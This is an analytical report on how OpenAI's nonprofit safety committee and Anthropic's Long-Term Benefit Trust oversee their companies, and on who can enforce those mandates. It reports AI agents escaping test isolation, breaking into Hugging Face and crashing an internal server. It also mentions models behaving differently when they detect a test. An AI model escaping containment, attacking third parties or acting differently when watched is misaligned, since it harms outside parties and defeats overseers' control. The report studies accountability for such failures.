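So the committee has delayed models without removing anyone, but the public does not know which ones, for how long or why. Kolter's word "requested" leaves open whether the committee gave a binding order or the managers agreed to wait. The lack of pushback may mean that managers respect the committee, or that its requests have so far caused them little inconvenience.

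Outsiders also can't easily tell who stopped a release. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI presented this as its own choice, and it may well have been, but the announcement could have read much the same if the committee had blocked the model. A short public record of each formal request, with the date and the reason, would let outsiders distinguish the committee's decisions from the managers'.

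### What did the committee know about the Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Employees had made several decisions about these tests over the previous two months. The table lists some of the main events and what the committee might have known or done about each. The 26 May event comes from Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, and the others come from Not For Private Gain.

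| Date in 2026 | Event at OpenAI | Open question about the committee |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Models have reached the open internet, and an internal team notices | Did anyone inform the committee? |
| 27 June | Staff link suspicious activity to an evaluation but advise that stopping it "was not required" | Did the committee see this advice? |
| 4 July | AI agents crash an internal server, which the company then patches | Did the committee learn the cause? |
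| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations | Did the company need the committee's approval? |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models broke into Hugging Face | When did the committee find out? |

None of these questions has a public answer. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee played any part in the events before the attack or whether it knew that earlier attempts to isolate the models had failed.

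The decision of 7 July is probably the most important for judging the committee's powers. OpenAI knew about a problem, had patched it and had to choose whether to restart the tests. Most people would call that a safety and security decision. But OpenAI was not releasing a model, so if the committee reviews only releases in practice, it would have had nothing to approve. The restructuring agreements mention the development of models as well as their deployment, which supports a wider reading of its powers.

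Managers could not have told the committee everything, because they did not know it all themselves. OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not run its systems for monitoring models' written reasoning on these evaluations. The company took about a week to realise that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. But an internal team had seen the models reach the internet in May, and OpenAI conceded in a later report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". If employees had been required to report every escape from a test environment to the committee, its members could have had about six weeks' warning.

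The committee's role after the attack is a little clearer. A spokesperson said that OpenAI was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee" (Shah, 2026, *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*). Overseeing the review is an appropriate but awkward job for the committee. If its members knew about the earlier escapes and let the tests continue, they would be overseeing a review of their own decision. If they didn't know, the review should explain why.

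Public investigators may find out how the committee carried out its oversight. On 9 September, Senator Josh Hawley gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and hand over records of its policies, procedures and handling of rogue AI activity, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) also list inquiries by the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general, and warn that talk of "rogue" agents can distract investigators from what managers decided. Such talk can also distract them from the committee, whose minutes and briefing papers would reveal more about its oversight than any record of what the agents did.

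### Who works for the committee?

Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation has any staff dedicated to overseeing OpenAI Group. The committee consists of part-time board members. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring. The hires it announced were for grantmaking and general operations. In September, the Foundation still had no chief executive of its own.

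The committee may have help that the public cannot see. The restructuring agreements require OpenAI Group to give the Foundation the personnel and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, under a support agreement that is also private. Not For Private Gain rates the company "potentially noncompliant" with this duty, which is a suspicion and not a finding. Even generous support would have a weakness if it consisted of borrowed employees, because they would be checking the work of colleagues and managers who may later decide on their pay or promotion.

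The Foundation could afford to hire its own staff. In March it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. Twenty safety specialists, at $1 million each for salary and equipment, would cost 2% of that. They could read incident reports as they came in, sit in on reviews of test results and tell the committee which reassuring claims in long briefings needed checking. Kolter has the technical background to do some of this himself, but he also has a university job.

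### What Anthropic must tell its Trust

Under the 2023 terms, Anthropic's Trust must receive advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the company's business or organisation. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* calls these terms "protective provisions". In start-up investing, that phrase usually means an investor's right to block a decision, but these provisions give the Trust only a right to notice.

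Notice can still be useful if the trustees have time to act on it. They could object in private, ask the directors they elected to vote against the plan or, in an extreme case, replace one of those directors before the board votes. Five days would probably be enough to object or speak to the directors, but not to find a new one. The public descriptions do not give the Trust's notice period for most actions.

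The Trust's right to information is broader. Morley and colleagues wrote that the trustees can request any information or resources "reasonably appropriate" to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting customers' confidential information. It may also refuse a request that would take clearly unreasonable expense or effort, if that manifestly outweighs the benefit to the Trust. This high bar favours the trustees in a dispute over expense or effort. The exception for customer information could cause more trouble, because some of the best evidence about a model's dangers comes from what customers do with it.

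Because the right covers resources as well as information, the trustees could presumably ask for staff or money to pay outside experts. On paper, they are in a stronger position than Meta's Oversight Board, which has to persuade Meta to renew its funding. But the trustees have to know what to ask for, and they will not request the report on a failed test they have never heard of.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its public policy on managing catastrophic risks, also lets the Trust refuse approval in one situation, described by Sharma (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*. Anthropic assesses the dangers of its models in a Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and whether the resulting plans for development or release can go ahead. However, both the board and the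 Trust must explicitly approve the report if the case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's systems add relatively little to the risks that other companies' AI already poses.

If a new Claude model could help a criminal attack a power grid, but a competitor had already released a model that was nearly as capable, Anthropic could argue that its own release would make little difference. The argument may be correct, but every company in the industry can use it, and the total risk can rise while each truthfully reports a small contribution. Stelling and colleagues similarly warned that safety policies that measure risk against competitors' models could let standards weaken across the industry. Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for this kind of argument, which managers under commercial pressure would find especially tempting.

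The right has two limits. First, it depends on the words "relies heavily". Managers could present the comparison with competitors as a minor point and base their case on their own safeguards, and the Trust's approval would then seem unnecessary. Sharma asks who ensures that Anthropic gets the required approvals before it proceeds, and how the company would resolve a disagreement between managers, the board and the Trust. Second, the right is set out in a company policy, which is usually much easier to change than a certificate of incorporation.

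### The founders' approval right over the Trust

Anthropic's documents also contain an approval right that restrains the Trust. Sharma notes that one of the board seats in the Trust's majority has additional approval requirements, which HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* describes more fully. The Trust elects three directors on its own and nominates a seventh, who could break a tie. But it cannot appoint or remove the seventh director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which HeadTopics expects the founders to control.

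If this account is right, the Trust freely controls only three of the seven seats, and the founders' consent matters even after they have accepted a nominee. If the seventh director refused to support dismissing Dario Amodei, the trustees could replace that director only if a committee that includes Amodei's sister agreed.

The founders can use this power simply by withholding consent. They do not need to win a stockholder vote or explain themselves to the public. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the same outlet's source that the Trust can hold Anthropic accountable on AI safety only up to a point.

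### Safety committees on company boards

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. Both of its members in October 2026, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, owed their seats to the Trust. Unlike OpenAI's committee, it is part of the company's board, so its members must balance the mission against stockholders' interests in every decision.

According to Sharma's summary of Anthropic's prospectus, an internal group called the Frontier Red Team examines before each release whether the model could help people carry out cyberattacks. The company then decides case by case whether to delay the model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. The safety and risk committee "helps oversee" model safety and security. That wording does not suggest that the committee can veto a release, though the board could give it that power.

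Even so, the committee gives the Trust a way to influence releases through directors it elected. Narasimhan and Liddell can question the Red Team directly and take their concerns to the full board. If they find that managers ignored a serious warning, the trustees could hear about it from them rather than from the chief executive. But the two directors owe Anthropic a duty of confidentiality, so they may need to rely on the Trust's own right to information before they pass on sensitive documents.

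Board safety committees may soon become more common. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump said he would name someone to oversee it.

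The accord is voluntary and appears to leave most of the design to the companies. One company could create a committee of independent directors who can halt a release, while another could ask two directors to read a report every quarter, and both could claim to have a board committee. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg's votes would elect the members either way. The auditor's value depends partly on whether it examines the models themselves or only the paperwork, and whether it reports to the board or to the managers whose work it checks.

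Still, a weak committee or audit could be an improvement at some companies. When Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve companies' safety policies, seven scored zero for involving internal auditors. The median score for having a dedicated risk executive was also zero, and the highest was Anthropic's 75%.

### Are approval rights easier to use than dismissal?

OpenAI's record suggests that powers short of dismissal are easier to use than dismissal itself. Its board has dismissed a chief executive once, and the dismissal lasted four days. The Safety and Security Committee has formally delayed models twice, apparently without resistance. A committee that asks for another month of testing does not need to find a new chief executive, employees are unlikely to threaten to leave over the delay, and if the committee is wrong, the company has lost a month.

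An approval right can also help a committee get information, because managers who cannot release a model without its consent have a good reason to answer its questions quickly. Kolter's testimony fits this, since many of the delays he described came from requests for information or more data before the final review. A body that can only replace directors has no similar routine opportunity to request information.

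But this works only if managers submit the decision for approval. Mira Murati testified that Sam Altman once told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip a safety board that reviewed models before release. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth. That safety board was not the committee Kolter chairs, but her account suggests how an approval right can fail without anyone openly defying it, and the people who should have reviewed the model may not know that they missed it.

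OpenAI's old board had a similar experience with ChatGPT. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", Khaleej Times reported. Zilis now works for one of Elon Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she is not a neutral witness, but Helen Toner also said the board had no advance notice. A right to approve releases would have helped the directors only if someone had told them a release was coming, or if the engineers could not have launched without a recorded approval.

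The second of these is easier to guarantee. A company can require the oversight body to sign off before its systems make a model available to customers, just as a bank may require two people to authorise a large payment. This control is harder to apply to research, where staff make hundreds of small decisions, none of which looks like a launch. The Hugging Face incident grew out of such decisions.

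Cost is the other reason for caution. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, told HeadTopics' source that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes expensive. A long delay at Anthropic could be very expensive. thezvi quotes a report that the company has agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years and cannot cancel most of these deals. It would keep paying for the computers while a finished model waited for approval. But Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, so it could afford a pause of several months if its leaders were willing.

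Sharma suggests that companies prepare for this by working out, before they approve a launch, how a 90-day delay would affect customers, cash and executives' pay. If a company overrides a pause, he also wants it to name the person responsible and record the reasons before the release. Both ideas would help an oversight body. If the finance chief has already worked out what a delay would cost, managers will find it harder to claim at the last minute that the company cannot afford one.

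An approval right also needs a means of enforcement in case managers act without approval. At OpenAI, the Foundation could replace the directors who allowed the breach, and the new board could dismiss the chief executive. The committee's requests may have met no resistance partly because everyone knows this. If so, a company that gave an oversight body approval rights but no say over directors would be giving it much less power than it seemed to.

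Neither power helps a body that hears only what managers choose to report, so employees willing to speak up matter. In October 2026, twenty House Democrats pressed OpenAI over its dismissal of safety researchers and asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep a pause on OpenAI's models in place until independent oversight exists (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The Foundation could let employees report concerns directly to people who work only for the Safety and Security Committee, though as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, it would first have to hire them.

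## Who can enforce an oversight mandate

If a company ignores a decision by its oversight body, the body can usually sue the company. If the body never uses its powers, someone else has to sue, and very few people have the right to.

### When a company ignores a decision

Section 225 of the Delaware General Corporation Law lets any stockholder or director ask the Court of Chancery to decide who validly holds a position as a director or officer. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Trust both hold stock, so either could use this procedure. The Foundation could do so, for example, if it removed a director of OpenAI Group and the company went on counting that director's vote. Either would have to show that the company's certificate of incorporation gives its shares the vote and that its own members had followed their voting rules. The Trust might therefore have to produce its private trust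 agreement.

The approval right of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee is harder to enforce because it comes from a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group. If managers released a model without the committee's consent, the Foundation would be the natural plaintiff. But its board would have to authorise a lawsuit against a company that nine of the board's eleven directors also help run.

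### What the attorneys general can do

Charity law lets state attorneys general act when a nonprofit's directors will not. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state, including those of nonprofits incorporated elsewhere. A petition published by the San Francisco Foundation cites a 1964 case, *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons*, as authority for his power to investigate transactions and enforce a charitable trust.

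An attorney general who thought the Foundation should have removed a director would probably need to show that its board had acted disloyally or carelessly. Showing that another board would have removed the director would not be enough. The case would be stronger if the Foundation's directors had known about a serious danger and ignored it, or had protected their own business interests.

The California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the state some ways to find this out. Members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior people from OpenAI Group every quarter. The office also receives the contract that contains the safety committee's approval right, and the Foundation must notify it before materially changing the committee's authority. When OpenAI owes the state 21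 days' notice of a larger change, the notice does not count as filed until it contains all the material facts, so an incomplete notice does not start the review period.

The agreement offers much less help once the state has found a breach. It sets no fines and no deadline for correcting the breach, and it does not let the attorney general replace anyone. He would have to ask a judge to order compliance, and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. The attorney general has also reserved all his other rights, so he could bring a case under general charity law.

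Enforcement is also difficult because OpenAI Group is not a party to the agreement. The agreement is between the attorney general and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, even though many of the promises concern what the company will do. If the company acted against one of them, the state might have to sue the Foundation for failing to make it comply. That could work, since the Foundation controls the company, but the Foundation would then have to defend conduct it was meant to prevent.

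The attorney general also made his decision not to oppose the restructuring conditional on the information OpenAI gave him being accurate and complete. If OpenAI withheld something important, he could argue that he is free to object. A judge would probably be reluctant to undo the restructuring, because investors have since put $122 billion into the company.

Outsiders can verify little of this. Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 commitments in the restructuring agreements and in September 2026 rated OpenAI "compliant" on only five. Two of those five were keeping its headquarters in San Francisco and keeping its charter on its website. The campaigners presumed compliance on eight more because they had no evidence either way, and they considered three potentially breached.

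The EyesOnOpenAI coalition has asked Attorney General Rob Bonta to revisit the agreement before OpenAI lists its shares, according to the Economic Security Project, one of whose directors belongs to the coalition. Bonta cannot rewrite the agreement alone, but he could ask OpenAI for new terms, and a credible threat to sue would improve his chances of getting them.

### California's lawsuit of November 2026

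Bonta sued the Foundation and OpenAI Group on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses them of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance through the unsafe testing that led to the Hugging Face attack. Neither claim is based on charity law, so the state does not have to show that the Foundation's directors neglected the mission, which would be harder to prove. It has to show that OpenAI misled people or acted unlawfully or unfairly, and that its testing endangered a considerable number of people.

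The state is seeking court orders, the return of money and any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court counted a separate violation for each customer who saw a misleading statement. A court order on how OpenAI may test its models would probably matter more, and it would cover some of what the safety committee is responsible for.

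OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He added that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

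The state also alleges in its complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. If the state's account is right, even an enforcer with subpoenas and a right to quarterly meetings struggled to learn what had happened, so a stockholder or journalist would have very little chance of finding out.

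A state may also hesitate to act against a company that brings it so much money. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that AI companies attracted $366 billion of venture capital to California in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), which announced the restructuring agreement, lists OpenAI's promise to stay in California among the concessions Bonta had won. Bonta still sued OpenAI a year later, but these interests might discourage a successor.

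Other states can sue OpenAI for harming their residents. Eight did so on 14 October 2026 under their consumer protection laws, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). Arizona argued that OpenAI had let commercial priorities overshadow its original mission, but the states are seeking penalties and an end to misleading claims about ChatGPT. Winning would not give them a say in how the Foundation uses its votes.

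California law sets a clearer penalty for breaking some of OpenAI's other promises. Under SB 53, the state's AI safety law, a developer that breaks its own published safety framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI wrote a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to comply with the law, and Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down" version of OpenAI's older safety policy. If OpenAI wrote the safety committee's right of approval into the new framework, skipping the committee could become a punishable violation. But the same penalties also give companies a reason to keep such frameworks short.

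### The annual report on the mission

The restructuring agreements require OpenAI Group to publish, at least once a year, a report demonstrating progress towards its mission. The report could help anyone who might enforce the agreements by making them less dependent on leaks and lawsuits for basic facts. Not For Private Gain had found no report by early September 2026 but expected one soon, because the restructuring had closed in late October 2025. If OpenAI Group has published a report since, the report has attracted little or no press coverage.

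The California agreement does not give a date for the first report, so OpenAI could argue that "annually" gives it until the end of the year. The agreement also does not specify the report's contents, so the company could fill it with medical discoveries and charitable grants and barely mention how the Foundation supervised the company. Attorneys general who wanted more would have to ask for it in their meetings or persuade a judge that such a report did not demonstrate progress.

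Not For Private Gain calls for the report to cover the safety committee's decisions and to give specific figures for its staff and funding. It also calls for disclosure of which directors OpenAI Group considers independent, and of whether the company still stands by a promise in its charter. Under that promise, OpenAI would stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to building artificial general intelligence first, and would help it instead. The promise would be hard to enforce in court, because OpenAI would largely decide for itself whether a rival was close enough and careful enough to qualify.

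By default, Delaware requires public benefit corporations to report to their stockholders only every other year and does not require them to make the report public, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic’s massive IPO is a stress test for public benefit corporations*. Michael Dorff, who directs a business law institute at the University of California, Los Angeles, compares the legal form to a workout partner, who makes you more likely to go to the gym but cannot force you to.

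### Stockholders' suits

Under section 367 of the Delaware Code, stockholders can sue over how a public benefit corporation's directors balanced competing interests only if they together own at least 2% of the company's shares. At a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%.

The difference is enormous for large companies. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, 2% of the stock would be worth about $17 billion, so only the Foundation, Microsoft and a few other large investors could sue. If OpenAI listed at the same value, a single investor with $2 million of stock could sue. Anthropic was worth more than $1 trillion when it listed, so its threshold is now about 0.0002% of the company. Its Trust would not qualify, because it holds one share with no economic rights, but it can replace directors without going to court.

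Overcoming the protection that section 365(b) gives directors is harder than meeting the threshold. A stockholder would need evidence that the board had not looked at the relevant facts, that directors stood to gain personally, or that the decision was absurd. If a board released a dangerous model after reading a thorough safety report and debating it for an afternoon, the stockholder would probably lose, even if the release went badly.

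A stockholder who wins might not recover damages from the directors either. Under section 365(c), directors without a conflict of interest do not act disloyally or in bad faith merely because they balanced competing interests badly, unless the certificate provides otherwise. Most companies excuse their directors from paying damages for honest mistakes, so a stockholder could realistically hope for, at most, an order that stops or reverses a decision.

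Stockholders have a better chance when they sue over conflicts of interest. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), written by advocates, points to a $20 billion contract between OpenAI and the chip company Cerebras, in which Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Adam D'Angelo all held personal stakes. A stockholder could challenge a deal like this under the ordinary rules on self-dealing, without relying on the public benefit. The deal would be much harder to attack if the directors with no stake had approved it after learning all the facts. Ten state attorneys general have also asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to look into Altman's dealings before OpenAI goes public.

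OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission in safety and security decisions. A lawsuit over that rule would not be about balancing competing interests, so the 2% threshold and the protection of section 365(b) might not apply. No court seems to have decided the question. The plaintiff would still have to prove what the directors had considered, which would be difficult because few boards record in their minutes that investors' interests led them to release a model early.

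It is also unclear which stockholders would bother to sue. An investor who wants more profit can use the same law against a board that delays a model for safety reasons. According to Head Topics, New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, said Anthropic's structure leaves "no avenue for public accountability through shareholder activism" because the founders hold so much power. Stockholders who cannot outvote the founders can still sue, but a lawsuit is slow and expensive, and any damages would normally go to the company rather than to them.

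### Who can enforce Anthropic's trust agreement

Anthropic's Trust has no beneficiaries who could sue its trustees, so its founding agreement has to give someone else this right. According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic can enforce the agreement, and so can groups of stockholders who have owned a large enough share of the company for long enough. Anthropic has not published the required share or period.

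This rule lets stockholders hold the trustees to the agreement, but not give them instructions. Somebody needs to be able to stop the trustees if, for example, they elect a director in return for a bribe. But a stockholder who merely disliked the trustees' choice would have no case if the trustees had followed the agreement.

However, the Trust's purpose includes the pursuit of profit as well as the mission. Investors could therefore claim that the trustees had breached the agreement by electing directors who cared too little about returns. Someone who thought the trustees cared too little about safety would first need to own a large block of Anthropic's shares or persuade the company to sue. The company is unlikely to do so, since its managers may well prefer trustees who rarely intervene.

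No one can enforce Anthropic's mission of developing advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity" on the public's behalf. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can enforce the balancing duty, and only the company and certain stockholders can enforce the trust agreement. If Anthropic had set up a charitable trust instead, Delaware's attorney general could probably have enforced it for the public, as she can at OpenAI. Members of the public can sue for compensation if a model injures them, but they could not make the trustees replace a director.

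There are good reasons not to let everyone sue. A competitor could tie up the trustees in court for years, and two members of the public could demand opposite decisions on humanity's behalf. A judge would have little basis for a ruling, because the meaning of socially responsible AI is currently "really contestable", according to Jill Fisch, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania. A named public representative with a small budget would avoid most of these problems, and Anthropic's documents could have provided for one.

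### What Musk's suit settled

The court dismissed Elon Musk's claims, so he won no order requiring the Foundation to use its powers differently. The dismissal alone does not mean that donors can never enforce a charity's mission, because courts can dismiss a case for reasons unrelated to who brought it, such as delay. But a future donor would probably need to show that the gift came with specific conditions, and most people have never given OpenAI anything, so they could not sue as donors.

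The suit did force witnesses to testify and made private documents public, including some about directors' financial interests. Other enforcers can now use this evidence, but producing it took a very rich plaintiff, who also owned a competing AI company.

### Independent evaluators

Nearly everyone who might enforce a mandate lacks reliable information about what happened inside the company. Gadinis (2026) argues that this is also the weak point in Anthropic's self-regulation. He thinks a company that makes its own rules has to choose principles, apply them openly, and then monitor and report its failures. He credits Anthropic for its published safety policy and for explaining why it held back its Mythos model, but he thinks it "still has further to go" on monitoring and that its unusual governance cannot make up for that.

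His main evidence is that insiders at Equity Funding in 1973, Enron in 2001, Lehman Brothers in 2008 and FTX in 2022 knew about the problems well before outsiders did. He thinks the danger is greater at an AI company, and he cites Anthropic's warnings to investors that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, that its monitoring does not cover every use of them, and that it may lose sight of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code. He looks to an outside evaluator because even sincere directors could lack the information they need.

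On the day California sued it, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which all study AI models, would begin assessments inside the company. They are to examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The programme includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and the publication of findings.

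Evaluators like these could supply much of the evidence that attorneys general and stockholders lack. If an evaluator had told the safety committee in writing in May 2026 that OpenAI's models were reaching the open internet, the committee could not later have claimed ignorance, and a court would have had a dated document. But evaluators who study models may never examine whether the directors did their job. They cannot remove a director or stop a release, and a company that chooses and pays its evaluators may not renew the contract of one who embarrasses it.

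Some of these limits would be fairly easy to reduce. The oversight body could choose the evaluators and receive their reports before the managers did, and at OpenAI the attorneys general could receive copies. The company would still pay, but it could no longer end the work or soften a report before the overseers had read it. The overseers would then have to decide how to respond to the findings, and at Anthropic hardly anyone outside the company could sue them if they did nothing.

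## Why companies leave the power to dismiss executives unclear

When people call the power to dismiss an AI company's leaders unclear, they may mean any of four things. The company may not have decided who holds the power, or it may have decided and kept the answer private. It may have published the answer in words that lawyers could read in more than one way. Or the words may be clear, but nobody has ever used the power.

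| Condition | Who knows the answer | What would settle it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | Nobody | A decision by the company | Reportedly, OpenAI's plans for its nonprofit in early May 2025 |
| Undisclosed | The company, its lawyers and probably its large investors | Publication or a leak | Anthropic's trust agreement until October 2026 |
| Ambiguous | Nobody for certain | New wording or a court ruling | "At least one current NFP director" in OpenAI's agreement with California |
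| Untested | Everyone knows the rule, but not what would happen | Use of the power | The OpenAI Foundation's right to remove directors |

Each condition needs a different remedy. Publishing a document does not help if the people who wrote it had not decided who holds the power, and better wording cannot show whether employees would accept a dismissal. Outsiders also have trouble telling whether a company has left the question undecided or has decided it privately, because the company is silent in both cases.

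### OpenAI between May and October 2025

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would continue to oversee and control its business, but gave few details. Bloomberg then reported that OpenAI had not decided whether the nonprofit could dismiss the new company's directors or executives. Not For Private Gain (2025) cited the report in a letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

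The campaigners were worried because the nonprofit had much more power under the old structure. It wholly owned OpenAI GP LLC, which managed the for-profit business, so it could run the business through its own manager. The operating agreement that listed the manager's exact powers was private. In the new company, the nonprofit would be a stockholder. The campaigners asked the attorneys general to require an explicit power to dismiss both directors and executives, or an equally strong way for someone independent to enforce the mission.

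In a letter dated 15 May to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI's lawyers listed the powers the nonprofit would have over the new company (*Response to Petition for Attorney General Action*, 2025). It would have the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them "at any time, for any reason". It would also have to consent to some major decisions, such as a sale of the company. The lawyers presented the list as a clarification, but it did not mention executives, and they conceded on the same page that "details remain to be determined".

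The letter already applied "sole" to appointments but not to removals, five months before the California agreement made the same distinction, so the difference probably didn't result from hurried drafting in October. OpenAI may already have been planning to let other stockholders remove directors too, though the lawyers did not mention this to Bonta when they set out the nonprofit's powers.

OpenAI may have settled the power over directors in the nine days after Bloomberg's report, or earlier without telling anyone outside. The public learned of it only when Obsolete published an account of the letter. Orson Aguilar, a leader of the coalition behind the petition, had forwarded the letter. Tyler Whitmer, one of the campaigners, was glad to learn of the power but called it "a far cry from the direct control" that the nonprofit already had.

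Who could dismiss OpenAI's executives remained unclear for longer. The terms announced in October gave the Foundation power over directors and some approval rights, but no stated power to dismiss the chief executive. If OpenAI considered adding that power, it does not seem to have publicly explained why it decided against it.

### Anthropic's trust agreement

Anthropic, by contrast, had decided on the terms of its agreement with its trustees but kept them private. In 2023 both Anthropic and its outside lawyers, Morley and colleagues, published long descriptions of the Trust without releasing the agreement itself. The descriptions gave the number of trustees and the length of their terms, but not how many trustees had to agree for the Trust to remove a director, or how large a majority of stockholders could override the trustees.

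The agreement was still private on 7 October 2026, when loops noted that the Trust did not have to file anything publicly about it. On 22 October, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the Swiss magazine Bilanz's version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, described the Trust as "intransparent".

Four days later, Anthropic filed its prospectus with 33 exhibits, the last two of which were "the trust and founder agreements", according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). So the listing did make the trust agreement public, about three years after Anthropic first described the Trust.

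Companies can redact parts of some contracts they file if they treat the information as confidential and it is not material to investors. Rijo found large redactions of chip prices and revenue targets in Anthropic's commercial agreements. Anthropic would find it hard to argue that the voting rules of the body that elects most of its board are immaterial.

A public document can still leave readers uncertain. On the first page of its prospectus, Anthropic says that the Trust "generally has the authority" to elect and remove the Class T directors. The word "generally" implies exceptions without listing them, so readers have to search a filing of more than 300 pages to find, for example, the special condition on one of the Trust's four seats. Most people will rely on press reports instead. KSL's report explains how the board's terms will change after most of the founders leave, but not how many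 trustees must agree to remove a director.

The filing also cannot show whether the original agreement was strong or weak. Any terms involving the founders' company, Founder LLC, must be recent, because Anthropic created that company for the listing. Readers would need the earlier version to know how easily stockholders could have overruled the trustees in 2024.

### Reassuring investors

Investors had good reason to dislike a board that could dismiss a chief executive overnight, as OpenAI's did in 2023. Obsolete suggests that OpenAI designed its May 2025 plan to satisfy both its critics and its investors by keeping the appearance of nonprofit control while changing the substance. This is a journalist's inference about motive, but it fits the reaction of SoftBank, a Japanese investment group that had put $30 billion into OpenAI and could take back $10 billion if the restructuring did not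 go ahead. The word "control" was broad enough to let both sides believe they had got what they wanted. Many people welcomed the May announcement as a victory for public pressure, but SoftBank's finance chief said that from his company's perspective "nothing has really changed".

OpenAI gave a different account of its investors' concerns. In the letter to Bonta, its lawyers wrote that many potential investors had declined because the old structure did not offer "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests". This complaint is about the kind of share investors could buy. OpenAI could have offered ordinary stock and still stated exactly who could dismiss whom. Obsolete read the passage as an admission that the nonprofit's oversight had put investors off, which goes further than the lawyers' wording.

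Large investors read contracts before they invest, so a vague public statement hides little from them. It is more likely to influence people who never see the contracts, such as employees with shares, customers and the general public. Silence can worry even them. In mid-2026, PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) called it a "binary unknown" whether Anthropic's founders would have control and whether the Trust would keep its status. The analysts scored the company's governance at 8.0 and expected the prospectus to move that score to between 5.5 and 8.5, the widest range in their scorecard. They evidently thought the missing details could disappoint investors much more than please them.

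A wish to reassure investors explains why OpenAI wanted a more familiar structure, but it doesn't explain very well why OpenAI published so little about the new structure.

### Bargaining with regulators

In May 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware could still try to stop OpenAI's restructuring, so the company had a reason not to commit itself early. If its directors were willing to give the nonprofit power over the board and, if the states insisted, over executives too, announcing both in May would have left them with one fewer concession to offer in September.

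For the sake of the negotiations, OpenAI's lawyers declined to argue about the extent of Bonta's authority, or about whether California or Delaware law applied. They said such disputes were "not profitably addressed in the current posture of productive cooperation". But those questions concern the regulator's powers, and nothing in the lawyers' list of the nonprofit's powers suggests that they deliberately left out a right to dismiss executives.

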